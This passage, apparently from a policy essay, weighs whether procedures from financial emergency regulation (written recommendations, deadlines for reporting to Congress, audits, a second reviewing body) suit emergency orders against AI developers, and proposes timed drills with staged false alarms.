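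The critic could add that the financial procedure works because of institutions that AI regulation lacks. Bank examiners have long-established legal powers, and the Federal Reserve's leaders have a protection from dismissal that Congress probably cannot give to an AI regulator. Even so, financial officials have stretched their powers. Skinner argues that in 2023 the guarantee for two banks and the open-ended lending to the rest together produced the broad protection that lawmakers had reserved for a joint resolution of Congress. If careful procedure did not prevent that, a similar procedure for AI might only make an arbitrary order against a company look respectable. On this view, a country would be safer giving officials a simple emergency power and relying on a strong court to check its use.

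Most of the borrowed steps have nothing to do with money. Officials who decide quickly on incomplete evidence, whether they are lending or prohibiting, may believe the first account they hear, use whatever measure is available, and explain themselves later or not at all. A written recommendation, a list of permitted actions, a deadline for telling Congress and an audit restrain them in either case. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) complained that private directives leave the industry and the public uninformed, and a seven-day report would address much of that complaint without slowing the order. The other models don't remove the need for these steps. An incident scale, for example, shows officials how serious an event is, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular event belongs on it.

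The reply is weaker for the examiners and the second body, because both depend on features that banking already has. An examiner learns only what the developer chooses to show unless the law grants a right of entry, and the second body simply approves what the technical body wrote if it has no separate source of evidence. If Congress could not provide these, it would do better to drop the second body and rely on a short expiry date and the judge.

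Officials could find out which is true before passing a law. They could give teams the evidence from the June order and the July attack in the sequence in which it arrived, and time their decisions. They could then stage false alarms, which the second body exists partly to catch. If that body approved 20 false alarms in a row, its real chance of catching one would very likely be below 14 percent, and the five hours it takes would be wasted. Some drills should begin without warning at 6 p.m. on a Friday, with one copy of the model on a server abroad.
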